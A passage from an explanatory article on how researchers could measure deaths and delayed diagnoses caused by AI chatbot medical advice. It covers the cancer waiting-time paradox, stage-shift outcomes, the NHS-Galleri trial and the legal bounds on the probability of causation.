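| Under 10 days | 2.5 years | 70.9% | 81.6% | 34.4% |
| 10–32 days | Over 5 years | 60.2% | 60.2% | 15.5% |
| 33–148 days | 4.6 years | 64.5% | 25.9% | 15.8% |
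| 149–365 days | 2.9 years | 67.3% | 5.4% | 16.8% |

The women diagnosed fastest had the worst survival and the most obvious disease. Those diagnosed slowest did almost as badly, although few of them had swelling at first.

Most earlier studies used a linear model, which cannot show the hazard of death falling and then rising. In such a model, each extra day multiplies the hazard by the same amount, so it can only rise throughout, fall throughout or stay level. When Soppe and colleagues fitted a linear model, the hazard ratio for every extra 100 days was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.04), which on its own would suggest that waiting hardly matters.

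They then used a restricted cubic spline, which joins curved pieces smoothly at points called knots, so the hazard can change direction. They tried three to six knots and kept five, which gave the best fit for the model's complexity. Both models adjusted for age, other illnesses, neighbourhood income and education, tumour type, year, insurer, symptoms and whether the first visit was to an emergency department. The spline produced a U-shaped curve with the lowest hazard at 80 days. Compared with that point, the hazard ratio was 1.29 (1.09 to 1.53) at 10 days and 1.13 (0.88 to 1.46) at 360 days. The linear model instead implies a hazard 5% to 6% lower at 360 days than at 80, since 0.98 to the power 2.8 is about 0.945.

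Soppe and colleagues attribute the high hazard at 10 days to severity that their adjustments failed to capture, because they know of no plausible way in which a faster diagnosis could kill people. The bottom of the curve therefore does not mark the best length of wait. The researchers caution that this residual confounding remains in the adjusted curve, and that separating it from the effect of waiting may take other methods, such as instrumental variables.

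Their case that long waits do harm is weaker than the shape of the curve suggests. The only statistically clear difference is among the shortest waits, where they attribute it to confounding. For the longest waits, the interval from 0.88 to 1.46 is compatible with a slight benefit from waiting a year or with a death rate nearly 50% higher. Some of the rise could also come from lead time, the extra survival that an earlier diagnosis appears to add when researchers count from the date of diagnosis. If two women first see a doctor on the same day and die on the same day, but one is diagnosed 280 days sooner, she appears to have survived 280 days longer.

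Other errors could hide harm. Some of the earliest claims may have concerned a different illness, which would make a woman's interval look longer than it was. When Soppe and colleagues measured the interval from a wider range of diagnoses, including digestive disorders and menopausal symptoms, the median grew from 33 to 113 days. The hazard was now lowest at about 60 days, and it was somewhat lower beyond 180 days than at 160. They suspect that unrelated visits made the longest waits look less harmful.

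### Doctors sort patients at each step

*Clinical assessment of recurrent cancer* (2026), a Danish study of patients whose cancer had returned, measured how much a GP's suspicion affects the speed of diagnosis. After adjustment for other differences, the median diagnostic interval was 60 days shorter when the GP suspected cancer than when the GP suspected no serious disease. Suspicion made no difference at the 90th percentile, among patients with the longest intervals.

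In *Time to diagnosis and mortality in colorectal cancer*, Tørring, Frydenberg and colleagues (2011) looked for the paradox in 268 patients from one Danish county, grouped by how the GP had interpreted their first symptoms. When the symptoms suggested cancer or another serious illness, the risk of dying within three years fell as the time to diagnosis increased to five weeks, and then rose. When the symptoms were vague, the pattern was reversed, although chance could explain it. The researchers argue that the early fall in risk occurs because doctors prioritise the sickest patients, but that this can't explain the later rise, which they take as evidence that delay increases mortality. The five-week turning point is only approximate because the study had so few patients.

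A larger study, *Evidence of advanced stage colorectal cancer with longer diagnostic intervals* (Tørring, Murchie and colleagues, 2017), pooled seven cohorts with 11,720 patients from Denmark, Scotland, England, Spain and Canada. It split the diagnostic interval at the date of referral to follow the sorting through two stages of care. Its outcome was the cancer's stage at diagnosis, which avoids the problem of lead time.

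Before referral, the odds of advanced cancer rose with the length of the wait from the first day to a peak at 90 days, then fell. After referral, they fell until 60 days and then slowly rose. The researchers attribute the difference to how well doctors can tell who is seriously ill. GPs send obviously ill patients to hospital at once and ask those with low-risk symptoms to wait and see. Most patients fall between these groups, and the length of their wait depends more on luck than on how ill they are. The rise over the first 90 days would then reflect the real effect of delay. Specialists have better tests and more experience of cancer, so they can identify the advanced cases and treat them first, which recreates the paradox that shorter waits are linked to more advanced disease.

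When the researchers analysed the whole interval from first visit to diagnosis, longer intervals were associated with lower odds of advanced cancer. A study that recorded only the whole interval would have missed the harm in its first part.

But that harm was small. Patients who waited 90 days for a referral had 8% higher odds of advanced cancer than those who waited 30. If 56% of patients would have advanced cancer after a 30-day wait, about 58% would after 90 days. The trend also weakened when the researchers left out the roughly 40% of patients whom a GP had referred on the day of their first visit, so the finding that harm begins on day one depends partly on those patients. Later work did not clearly repeat that finding. *Advanced-stage cancer and time to diagnosis* (Tørring, Falborg, Jensen and others, 2019) found flat trends before referral for both colorectal and lung cancer.

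Comparisons among patients with vague symptoms can also be unfair. Redaniel, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Intervals and Its Association with Breast, Prostate, Lung and Colorectal Cancer*, found that longer intervals were associated with lower mortality among colorectal and lung cancer patients whose symptoms were not on the official list of warning signs. Doctors may have investigated sicker patients sooner after noticing weight loss, a grey face or an abnormal blood test that the coded symptom did not record.

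### What the wider literature found

Neal, Tharmanathan and colleagues (2015), in *Is increased time to diagnosis and treatment in symptomatic cancer associated with poorer outcomes?*, reviewed 177 articles covering 209 studies and about 400,000 patients. The studies measured 15 intervals and too many different outcomes to combine statistically. Tope, Farah and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of lag time to cancer diagnosis and treatment on clinical outcomes*, counted 142 results in the review that showed no association, 91 that linked longer waits to worse outcomes and 23 that linked them to better ones.

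This tally can't settle the question, because only seven of the 177 articles tried to deal with the waiting time paradox, for example by analysing patients with very fast diagnoses separately. If the same bias affects most of the other 170, adding more of them does not cancel it out. Most of the seven linked longer intervals to worse outcomes, particularly death. That is better evidence than the overall count, but much of it comes from Tørring's group, and Tørring also co-wrote the review.

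Neal and colleagues concluded that faster diagnosis probably helps, though how much varies by cancer. The evidence was strongest for breast, colorectal, head and neck, and testicular cancer and for melanoma. They could not say how large the benefit is or which part of the wait matters most.

Esteva, Leiva and colleagues (2022), in *Relationship between time from symptom's onset to diagnosis and prognosis*, also used a spline and adjusted for more signs of severity, but found no association. They followed 769 Spanish patients and, unlike Soppe and the Danish researchers, measured the wait from the first symptom. Patients dated that symptom in interviews held an average of 47 days after diagnosis. The median time to diagnosis was 4.2 months.

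| Time from first symptom to diagnosis | Hazard ratio for death, unadjusted | Hazard ratio for death, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.9 months | 1 | 1 |
| 1.9–4.2 months | 1.00 (0.76–1.33) | 1.24 (0.80–1.94) |
| 4.2–8.4 months | 0.67 (0.49–0.91) | 0.80 (0.48–1.34) |
| Over 8.4 months | 0.72 (0.53–0.97) | 1.01 (0.62–1.66) |

Before adjustment, patients who waited more than 4.2 months seemed to have about a 30% lower hazard of death, but this apparent benefit disappeared after adjustment. Emergencies probably contributed to it, since 67% of the patients with the fastest diagnoses had first gone to an emergency department, compared with 33% of those with the slowest.

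Esteva and colleagues suggest that the biology of the tumour matters more than the wait. Their data are consistent with this but do not establish it, because the interval from 0.62 to 1.66 includes a hazard two-thirds higher after a long wait, which would be a serious harm. They also fault the earlier Danish work for not adjusting for confounders, though the 2011 study did adjust for tumour site, age, sex and other illnesses. Several cohort studies of primary malignant bone tumours have found no effect of delay, but the review *Actionable diagnostic delay in primary malignant bone tumors* (2026) points out that such results do not establish a safe period for watching a worrying symptom.

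### Why adjusting for stage can hide the harm

Adjusting for stage at diagnosis as a measure of severity can hide the harm of delay, because delay can change the stage. In the earlier example, a longer wait moved 10 of 100 patients from early-stage to late-stage cancer, and five more patients died. A researcher who compared only patients at the same stage would find 90% survival among early-stage patients and 40% among late-stage patients, whether or not they had waited longer. The researcher would miss the five extra deaths because the adjustment treats those 10 cancers as if they had been late-stage before the wait.

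Variables like this are called mediators, because the effect passes through them. Stage is hard to handle because it is partly a mediator and partly a confounder. Some cancers have already spread when the first symptom appears, and others spread while the patient waits. The stage recorded at diagnosis doesn't show which happened. Esteva and colleagues consider the stage at first symptom an important confounder, but nobody measures it.

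Comparing patients at the same stage can even make delay look helpful. A patient diagnosed with stage IV cancer after a one-week wait almost certainly already had stage IV disease when the symptom began, and may have a fast-growing tumour. A patient who reaches stage IV after a year may have a slower-growing tumour, and if so, could live longer despite the delay.

Soppe and colleagues left stage out of their main analysis for this reason. When they added it as a check, the curve barely changed. That could mean that little of the effect passes through stage. But their registry used only three broad stage categories, and 66% of the women were in the most advanced one, where further growth would not change their recorded stage.

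Other adjustments carry the same risk. Esteva and colleagues also left out stage, but they adjusted for whether surgery aimed to cure the patient and whether the patient had chemotherapy, both of which depend heavily on stage. They also adjusted for bowel obstruction and emergency admission, which can be signs of an aggressive tumour or the result of leaving a slower-growing one too long. These adjustments may therefore have removed some of the harm from delay that the study was trying to measure.

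### People missing from these cohorts

All these studies include only people diagnosed with cancer, which excludes most people with rectal bleeding or a persistent cough. They can therefore help estimate how much a delay harms someone who has cancer, but not how much harm results from a given number of AI consultations. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about rectal bleeding and 100 of them have cancer. If the advice delays care for 10 of the 100, and delay raises their risk of death by 5 percentage points, the expected harm is 0.5 deaths per 10,000 people. A cancer cohort can provide only the 5-point estimate. It has no data on the 9,900 people without cancer, some of whom the advice may have spared an unnecessary visit.

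A cohort can also leave out people with cancer. Imagine that 100 people with cancer wait a year, 10 die before they are diagnosed, and 45 of the remaining 90 die later. Mortality would be 50% in a cohort of diagnosed patients, but 55% among everyone who waited. Soppe and colleagues excluded women whose cancer was found at autopsy. They also excluded women without continuous insurance, many of whom might use a chatbot because they cannot pay for a visit.

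The pooled colorectal study left out 1,584 patients, 11% of the original total, because they had not seen a primary care doctor before their diagnosis. Some will have gone straight to hospital as emergencies. This group would include a man whose bowel becomes blocked after a chatbot has reassured him about his bleeding for six months. A study of AI advice needs to count patients like him, but a cohort that starts with a GP visit cannot include them.

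### Severity and the decision to ask a chatbot

Severity confounds studies of AI advice because it affects both whether people consult a chatbot and how fast they see a doctor. Suppose that, among the 200 patients discussed earlier, 20% of the severe cases and 60% of the mild ones ask a chatbot, perhaps because people who are very ill go straight to hospital. Suppose also that the advice has no effect on anyone.

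| | AI users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 20 | 80 |
| Mild cases | 60 | 40 |
| Fast diagnosis | 45% | 70% |
| Deaths | 53% | 68% |

AI would wrongly appear to delay diagnosis and save lives. If people mostly asked AI when their symptoms got worse, both errors would reverse, and it would appear to speed up diagnosis and cause deaths.

Most of these cohorts also measure the wait only from the first visit to a doctor, whereas AI advice mainly affects the wait before it. A woman might read that her bloating is probably due to her diet and wait four months before seeing a doctor. By then her abdomen is visibly swollen, so the doctor suspects cancer immediately and she is diagnosed eight days later. In a cohort like Soppe's, she would be in the group diagnosed fastest. If she died, her death would lower that group's survival, although she had waited for months. Long patient intervals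 may therefore be one cause of the paradox, and bad advice from a chatbot could strengthen it.

Direct evidence on the patient interval is limited and mixed. Of the studies Neal and colleagues reviewed, two linked longer patient intervals to worse survival from melanoma, while one of lung cancer and one of stomach cancer linked them to better survival. Esteva and colleagues asked patients what they had done about their first symptoms. Five years later, 41% of those who said they had waited had died, compared with 42% of those who said they had gone to a doctor. These figures are not adjusted for severity, and people probably see a doctor sooner when they feel worse.

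At this stage patients triage themselves. They know less than a GP, but they respond to symptoms that no medical record contains, so a study based on records cannot adjust for those symptoms.

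## Stage at diagnosis and other measures of harm

Random assignment would remove the confounding by severity, but a trial that counted deaths would take years, and chatbots go out of date within months. *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* describes an American lung screening trial that needed more than 50,000 people and over seven years of follow-up to show a 20% fall in lung cancer deaths. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from Grail on full results*, the cancer researcher Nitzan Rosenfeld says that a full trial of an early detection test would take close to two decades, by which time the test would probably be obsolete.

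Researchers can get an answer much sooner from stage at diagnosis. A stage shift is a change in how far cancers have spread by the time doctors diagnose them. If AI advice causes harmful delays, the shift should be towards late-stage cancer (stages III and IV).

### The share of late cancers and the number of them

Researchers can measure a stage shift as a change in the share of cancers that are late-stage or in the number of late-stage cancers per 100,000 people, and the two measures can give different answers. Suppose doctors normally diagnose 100 cancers a year among 100,000 people. If a chatbot persuades many healthy people to ask for tests, and doctors find 50 more small, early-stage cancers, the late-stage share falls even if the number of late-stage cancers stays the same.

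| Per 100,000 people | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage cancers | 55 | 105 |
| Late-stage cancers | 45 | 45 |
| Late-stage share | 45% | 30% |

The share has fallen by a third, but just as many people have late-stage cancer. The share can also rise without anyone being harmed. If reassurance from AI led people to skip visits at which doctors would have found 20 harmless cancers by chance, the late-stage share would rise from 45% to 56% (45 ÷ 80).

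The number of late-stage cancers avoids this problem but can mislead in the first months of a delay. Suppose a group normally has 100 cancer diagnoses a year, 45 of them late-stage, and AI advice postpones every diagnosis by one month and raises the late-stage share to 47%. In the first year, doctors make only eleven months' worth of diagnoses, about 92, of which 43 are late-stage. The number of late-stage cancers has fallen even though the delay is doing harm. It rises to 47 in the second year. A study of AI advice should therefore report both the number and the share of late-stage cancers, and continue until the total number of cancers diagnosed in the two groups is about the same.

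### Lead time, length bias and overdiagnosis

Lead time, which may have affected the ovarian cancer results, can distort survival rates. If women die of cancer at 70 whether doctors diagnose them at 64 or at 67, the earlier diagnosis raises five-year survival from 0% to 100%. In a study of AI advice, the same distortion would exaggerate the harm of a later diagnosis. Researchers can avoid it by measuring survival from a date that the advice could not have changed, such as the day of random assignment.

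Length bias arises because slow-growing tumours are easier to catch. Suppose 10 fast and 10 slow tumours appear in a town each year. A test can detect the fast ones for six months before they cause symptoms, and the slow ones for four years. On any given day there are about 5 fast and 40 slow tumours to find, so 89% of the tumours a single round of testing could detect are slow. Patients diagnosed through the test will live longer than other patients, even if the test helps nobody.

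Something similar could happen with chatbots. A man whose slow-growing tumour causes slight bleeding for a year has many more chances to ask a chatbot about it than a man whose fast-growing one puts him in hospital within two weeks. Chatbot users with cancer would then tend to have slower-growing tumours, and would do better for that reason alone.

Overdiagnosis is the diagnosis of a cancer that would never have caused a problem. An example is a slow prostate cancer in a man of 80 who would have died of heart disease without knowing about it. He is counted as a survivor with an early-stage diagnosis. Researchers can distinguish overdiagnosis from earlier detection by comparing total diagnoses in tested and untested groups over time. If a test only brings diagnoses forward, the untested group's total eventually catches up, but overdiagnosis leaves a permanent gap. AI advice probably causes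 less overdiagnosis than screening does, because screening tests people without symptoms, and most people who ask about a symptom have one. But advice that sends people with minor complaints for scans would cause some.

### The NHS-Galleri trial

All of these problems affect NHS-Galleri, a trial of a blood test for DNA from many types of cancer. It is relevant here because, according to *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*, it was the first screening trial to use the number of late-stage cancers as its main outcome. The trial screened people who were not under investigation for cancer and did not test advice to people with symptoms, so it provides no evidence about whether chatbots delay care.

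The researchers took blood from 142,250 people in England aged 50 to 77, up to three times at yearly intervals. They tested the samples from a randomly chosen half and stored the rest. They had hoped to see about 20% fewer late-stage cancers in the tested group, among 12 types that cause most cancer deaths. GRAIL (2026), which makes the test and funded the trial, announced the full results in May 2026. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026) published them in September in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*. The rate ratio in the table is the rate in the tested group divided by the rate in the control group.

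| 12 cancer types | Tested | Control | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages I and II | 647 | 559 | 1.16 (1.03–1.30) |
| Stages III and IV | 706 | 688 | 1.03 (0.92–1.14) |
| Stage IV alone | 341 | 394 | 0.86 (0.74–1.00) |
| Late-stage share | 52% | 55% | |

The share of cancers diagnosed at a late stage fell by three percentage points, while the number of late-stage cancers rose slightly. The share alone would have seemed mildly encouraging, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Sasieni and colleagues reject the share as a measure of success because overdiagnosis could lower it without reducing advanced disease.

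The favourable reading is that the test is finding cancers before they reach stage IV, and that three years was too short to see the full benefit. The first round of testing picks up a backlog of undiagnosed cancers, many of them already at stage III. Results then improved, with the ratio for stages III and IV combined falling from 1.19 in the first round to 0.95 in the second and 0.88 in the third. Stage IV cancers fell by 9%, 22% and 26% in the same rounds. GRAIL argues that some of the extra stage III cancers would otherwise have reached stage IV, and expects more late-stage cancers to be diagnosed in the control group.

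Sceptics reply that the trial missed its main goal. Formal testing stopped there under the rules set in advance, so the stage IV result can suggest a benefit but not establish one. Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research told the Science Media Centre that GRAIL's explanation for the stage III cancers was speculative. *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III and* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that an editorial published with the results gave "an unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test was ready for population-wide screening.

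GRAIL's explanation can account for only part of the result. The tested group had 53 fewer stage IV cancers but 73 more at stage III (360 against 287). Even if all 53 had been found at stage III instead of stage IV, that would leave 20 extra stage III cancers and 88 extra early-stage ones. Those must be due to chance, overdiagnosis, or cancers in the control group that have not yet been found. Sasieni and colleagues think earlier detection is the likely reason for the extra early-stage cancers, but acknowledge that they cannot yet rule out overdiagnosis.

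The stored blood should help settle this. The trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Does screening with the Galleri test in the NHS reduce the likelihood* (2021), includes a plan to test the control group's first samples and compare how many cancers doctors eventually diagnose in people who test positive in each group. The researchers will also repeat the stage analysis with another 12 months of data, according to NHS-Galleri's *Did the test help find cancer early?*.

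*The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial* dates the last blood samples to July 2024. Mortality analyses are due three and six years after the final visits, so they will cover deaths up to about mid-2027 and mid-2030. The results may still be unclear, because the researchers did not design the trial to be large enough to detect a difference in deaths.

### How many cancers a study of AI advice would need

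Suppose that 45% of cancers are late-stage without AI advice and 47% with it. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.47 × 0.53) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,700 cancers.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a rise of one point instead of two would take about four times as many cancers.

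The NHS-Galleri control group had 3,400 cancers of all types among 71,128 people in about three and a half years. At that rate, a trial would need about 203,000 people over 50 in each group to observe 9,700 cancers per group. If the researchers could only encourage AI use, and this changed whether 30% of people used it, they would need about 11 times as many people. Detecting the same change in the number of late-stage cancers, rather than in their share of all cancers, would take about 18,000 cancers per group, because the total number of cancers also varies by chance.

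Only national cancer registries are likely to provide such numbers. The 64,489 cancers in the English audit would be enough if researchers knew which patients had consulted AI before their diagnosis. But registries do not record this, and the comparison would not be randomised.

### From stage to deaths

The earlier calculation, in which moving 10 patients to late-stage cancer led to five extra deaths, works for a stage shift of any size. If AI advice moves 2 in every 100 cancers from early to late stage, and five-year survival is 90% for early-stage cancer and 50% for late-stage cancer, the number of extra deaths is

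2 × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.8 per 100 cancers.

This figure is rough, mainly because tumours that spread during a short delay are probably fast-growing and might have killed the patient anyway. If such patients had a 70% chance of surviving with a prompt diagnosis, the estimate would be 0.4 deaths instead of 0.8. Lead time also explains part of the gap in survival between the stages. But the calculation leaves out any harm to patients whose tumours grew during the delay without reaching a later stage.

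The estimate also depends on the type of cancer. GRAIL gives five-year survival in England as 64.2% at stage III and 11.0% at stage IV for colorectal cancer, but 24.7% and 6.2% for oesophageal cancer. If the 53 fewer stage IV cancers in its trial had all moved to stage III, this method would predict about 28 fewer deaths using the colorectal figures and 10 using the oesophageal ones.

Screening trials offer some support for using the number of late-stage cancers as a guide to deaths. *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* (Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 57 trials and found a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.91 for lung cancer but only 0.58 for bowel cancer. A total that combines many cancers is harder to interpret, because the same fall could come from cancers in which stage greatly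 affects survival or from those in which it has little effect. Before the NHS-Galleri results were published, the model in *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* predicted 6% to 23% fewer late-stage cancers over three years, but only 6% to 9% fewer cancer deaths over five years.

Researchers used this method to estimate the harm from delayed diagnosis during the COVID-19 pandemic, when screening stopped and many people stayed away from doctors. In *An inverse stage-shift model*, Degeling, Baxter and colleagues (2021) moved some Australian patients from the earliest stage of four cancers to the next one and applied that stage's survival rates. They predicted 88 extra deaths over five years from a three-month delay and 349, about four times as many, from a six-month delay. If delays caused by AI advice follow the same pattern, a few long delays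 could do more harm than many short ones, and the average delay would be a poor guide to deaths.

For three of the four cancers, Degeling and colleagues estimated the size of the stage shift from published links between waiting time and survival, which the waiting time paradox may distort. A study of AI advice could measure the shift directly and use only the part of the model that starts from the stage shift. It would also have to show that a delay had occurred, which the pandemic modellers could assume.

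### Faster outcomes for acute conditions

Appendicitis, stroke and severe infections have no equivalent of cancer stage, but they can show harm within hours or days.

The longer appendicitis goes untreated, the more likely the appendix is to burst, or perforate. The share of appendicitis cases that are perforated has the same weakness as the share of cancers that are late-stage. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases are perforated, or 20%. If AI advice keeps 150 people with mild appendicitis at home and they recover without treatment, the share rises to 24% (200 ÷ 850) with no additional perforations. Researchers should therefore count perforations per 100,000 people, but perforations are rare. Appendicitis affects roughly 100 in 100,000 people a year, so a trial with 50,000 people in each group might see 10 perforations per group in a year, and even a doubling to 20 could be due to chance.

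For a stroke caused by a clot, doctors normally give clot-dissolving drugs within four and a half hours of the first symptoms. The average time to treatment can fall even when patients delay longer, because it includes only people who receive treatment. Suppose 80 patients are treated after two hours and 20 after four, an average of 2.4 hours. If a chatbot's reassurance keeps those 20 at home until it is too late for the drug, the average falls to 2 hours. A better approach is to measure the time from first symptom to emergency call for every stroke patient, along with the share who reach hospital in time for treatment. The time to the call also separates the patient's decision from the speed of the ambulance and the hospital.

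Emergency presentation, when someone's cancer is found through an emergency visit or admission, is a useful measure because registries already record it. Sasieni and colleagues note that it is associated with poorer survival even among patients with the same type and stage of cancer, so it may reveal harm that stage at diagnosis does not. In their trial, there were 225 emergency presentations in the tested group and 286 in the control group, a 21% reduction. For AI advice, though, a rise would be ambiguous. If a chatbot sends a man with rectal bleeding to the emergency department two months before he would have seen a GP, it adds an emergency presentation but speeds up his diagnosis. Researchers would therefore need to record how ill people were when they arrived, for example whether the bowel was already blocked.

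Admission to intensive care indicates severe illness, but it also depends on how many beds are free and whether doctors think the patient would benefit. Helpful advice can also increase admissions. If a chatbot persuades a woman with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to call an ambulance, she may spend a week in intensive care instead of dying at home. Counting intensive care admissions and deaths together would keep her survival from looking like harm, but would not show it as a benefit. Sasieni and colleagues made a similar adjustment for cancer by adding fatal cancers of any stage to those diagnosed at stages III and IV. With this adjustment, the ratio for all routinely staged cancers was 1.04, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.12.

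## Partial causes: how much of a bad outcome is due to the advice

A well-run study might find that AI advice causes 15 extra deaths per 100 patients with some illness, but it would not identify which deaths the advice caused. A court has to decide whether the advice caused one particular patient's death.

In American law, a plaintiff who blames a drug for an illness must prove both general causation (the drug can cause the illness) and specific causation (it caused the plaintiff's illness). *Differential Etiology* (Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Ms Jones, loosely based on a real case, who developed type 2 diabetes several years after she began taking the cholesterol drug Lipitor. She also had a high body-mass index, high blood pressure and a diabetic parent, and had reached an age when the risk rises. Scientists mostly study general causation, so experts usually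 have to argue about specific causation from the same data about groups.

### From two risks to one third

Suppose 100 people with the same serious illness consult a chatbot, and 45 die within five years. If none of them had consulted it, 30 would have died. Writing R1 for the risk with the consultation and R0 for the risk without it:

- risk difference: R1 − R0 = 45% − 30% = 15 percentage points
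- excess fraction: (R1 − R0) ÷ R1 = 15 ÷ 45 = one third

The risk difference is a share of all 100 people, while the excess fraction is a share of the 45 deaths. The probability of causation is the probability that a harm which occurred would not have occurred without the exposure, here the AI consultation. It can differ from the excess fraction. If 15 of the 45 deaths are extra, the excess fraction is one in three, but the probability that any given death was due to the advice may be different.

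The excess fraction also equals 1 − 1 ÷ (risk ratio), so it reaches one half when the risk ratio is 2. Tian and Pearl (2000) point out in *Probabilities of Causation* that courts have often required a ratio above 2 before they accept that an exposure more probably than not caused a harm. The ratio here is 1.5, so all 45 families would lose under that rule. The ratio method of calculating partial damages would instead award each family a third of its damages.

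Both approaches assume that the excess fraction equals the probability of causation. That is true only if the comparison used to estimate R0 is free of confounding, the exposure never helps anyone, and the person is typical of the group.

### No confounding

Researchers usually estimate R0 from people who did not use AI. Suppose 30% of non-users and 45% of users died. If the users were sicker to begin with and 36% of them would have died without AI, the excess fraction is 9 ÷ 45 = 20%. If they were healthier and 20% would have died without AI, the fraction is 25 ÷ 45 = 56%, high enough to win the case.

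Random assignment removes this problem for the people in a trial, but people who choose an exposure themselves may respond to it differently. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over the death of Mr A, who chose to take a drug. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients assigned to the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 who went without. The excess fraction is 2 ÷ 16 = 12.5%, so the manufacturer seems to have a strong defence.

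Mr A's side has data on 2,000 patients who made their own choice. Only 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who did not. The trial implies that if none of the 2,000 had taken the drug, 28 of them (1.4%) would have died. The people who avoided the drug account for all 28 of those deaths, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it. The probability that the drug killed Mr A is therefore 100%, even though the lower death rate among those who chose it seems to help the manufacturer even more.

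Tian and Pearl made up the numbers, and the calculation ignores sampling error. Still, we could learn more about a single death by combining a trial of AI advice with records of people who chose to use AI than from the trial alone.

### Advice that saves some people and kills others

Epidemiologists often call the assumption that the exposure never helps anyone "no prevention". It may be reasonable for asbestos, but it is not for a chatbot, whose advice may lead one man with a stroke to go to hospital and another to stay at home.

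Suppose 1,000 people consult a chatbot, and 100 of them would have died without its advice. The advice saves 30 of those 100, but 30 other people die because of it. There are still 100 deaths, so the risk difference and the excess fraction are both zero. But the advice caused 30 of the 100 deaths, so the probability of causation for a death picked at random is 30%.

The same two risks can therefore be consistent with very different numbers of deaths due to the advice. Each of the 100 people in the example belongs in one row of the table below. All three columns give 45 deaths with the advice and 30 without it.

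| | Advice saves nobody | Advice saves 10 | Advice saves 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die with or without the advice | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Die only because of the advice | 15 | 25 | 45 |
| Live only because of the advice | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Live with or without the advice | 55 | 45 | 25 |
| Probability of causation | 33% | 56% | 100% |

The advice must have killed at least 15 people to produce 15 extra deaths. It cannot have killed more than the 45 who died, or more than the 70 who would have lived without it. Dividing these limits by the 45 deaths gives Tian and Pearl's bounds:

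max(0, (R1 − R0) ÷ R1) ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(1, (1 − R0) ÷ R1)

The lower bound is 15 ÷ 45, or one third. The upper bound is capped at 1, because 70 ÷ 45 is more than 1. A perfect trial with millions of participants would leave the same range, because it would measure R1 and R0 exactly but could not show what would have happened to each person under the other condition. Tian and Pearl showed that the bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without more information or assumptions.

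If there is no confounding, a risk ratio above 2 is therefore enough to show that causation is more likely than not, but it is not necessary. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) notes that the probability can exceed 50% when the ratio is below 2, as it does in the middle column. The upper bound helps a defendant only when the illness is very deadly. If R0 were 60% and R1 were 80%, the bounds would be 25% and 50%, and no family could show that the advice was more likely than not to blame.

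The right-hand column is hard to believe, because the advice would have had to prevent every death that would have happened without it and cause 45 others. Knowing more about the patients can rule out some of these possibilities. Suppose that, of the 1,000 people in the earlier example, 500 asked about back pain and 500 about chest pain. Deaths rose from 50 to 80 among those with back pain, whom the chatbot reassured too readily, and fell from 50 to 20 among those with chest pain. The excess fraction for everyone is still zero, but at least 30 of the 80 deaths among those with back pain were due to the advice. The lower bound therefore rises from zero to 30% for all 100 deaths, and to 37.5% for a patient with back pain who died.

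Partial knowledge of how the causes are connected can also narrow the range, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026). The exposure and outcome also no longer have to be yes-or-no. Shu and Li (2026) proved in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* that a single formula gives sharp bounds for any number of categories when there are both trial and observational data. The formula would suit AI advice, which can range from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and cancers, which can be at any of four stages.

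A simpler remedy is to define the exposure as wrongly reassuring advice instead of any AI consultation. Such advice will rarely prevent a bad outcome, so the excess fraction should be closer to the probability of causation. It could still prevent a few, since a patient who stays at home avoids the risks of an unnecessary operation.

### Whether the person is typical

An excess fraction of one third is an average over 45 deaths. It applies to any one of them only if we know nothing that distinguishes that patient from the others. Suppose half of the 100 patients had slow-growing tumours, half had fast-growing ones, and the advice helped no one.

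| | Deaths without the advice | Deaths with it | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 slow-growing tumours | 5 | 20 | 75% |
| 50 fast-growing tumours | 25 | 25 | 0% |
| All 100 patients | 30 | 45 | 33% |

The figure of one third is wrong for every patient whose type of tumour is known. A lawyer for someone with a slow-growing tumour would cite 75%, and the defence in cases involving other tumours would cite zero. Dividing patients further by age, symptoms and general health would make the comparison group more like the individual patient, but would soon leave too few people in it to estimate the risks.

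The chat log and medical records may matter more than any of these characteristics. If a woman had already booked the earliest appointment and kept it, the advice did not delay her, even if it delayed other users. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff has to establish several separate probabilities, including the probability that the advice changed what she did.

An excess fraction also depends on where and when it is measured. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, give the example of phenylketonuria, a genetic condition that can lead to severe intellectual disability, but only in people who eat too much of the amino acid phenylalanine. In a population that ate very little of it, the share of disability due to the gene would be close to zero. Similarly, a two-week delay caused by a chatbot may be harmless where patients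 can then see a doctor the next day but deadly where they must wait another two months, so a court could not safely apply a figure from one health system to a death in another.

### Deaths that were coming anyway

Even without confounding, and even if the exposure never helps anyone, the excess fraction can miss most of the cases in which the exposure played a part. Greenland and Robins give an example of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, compared with the 18 who would have developed it without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6 ÷ 24 = 25%.

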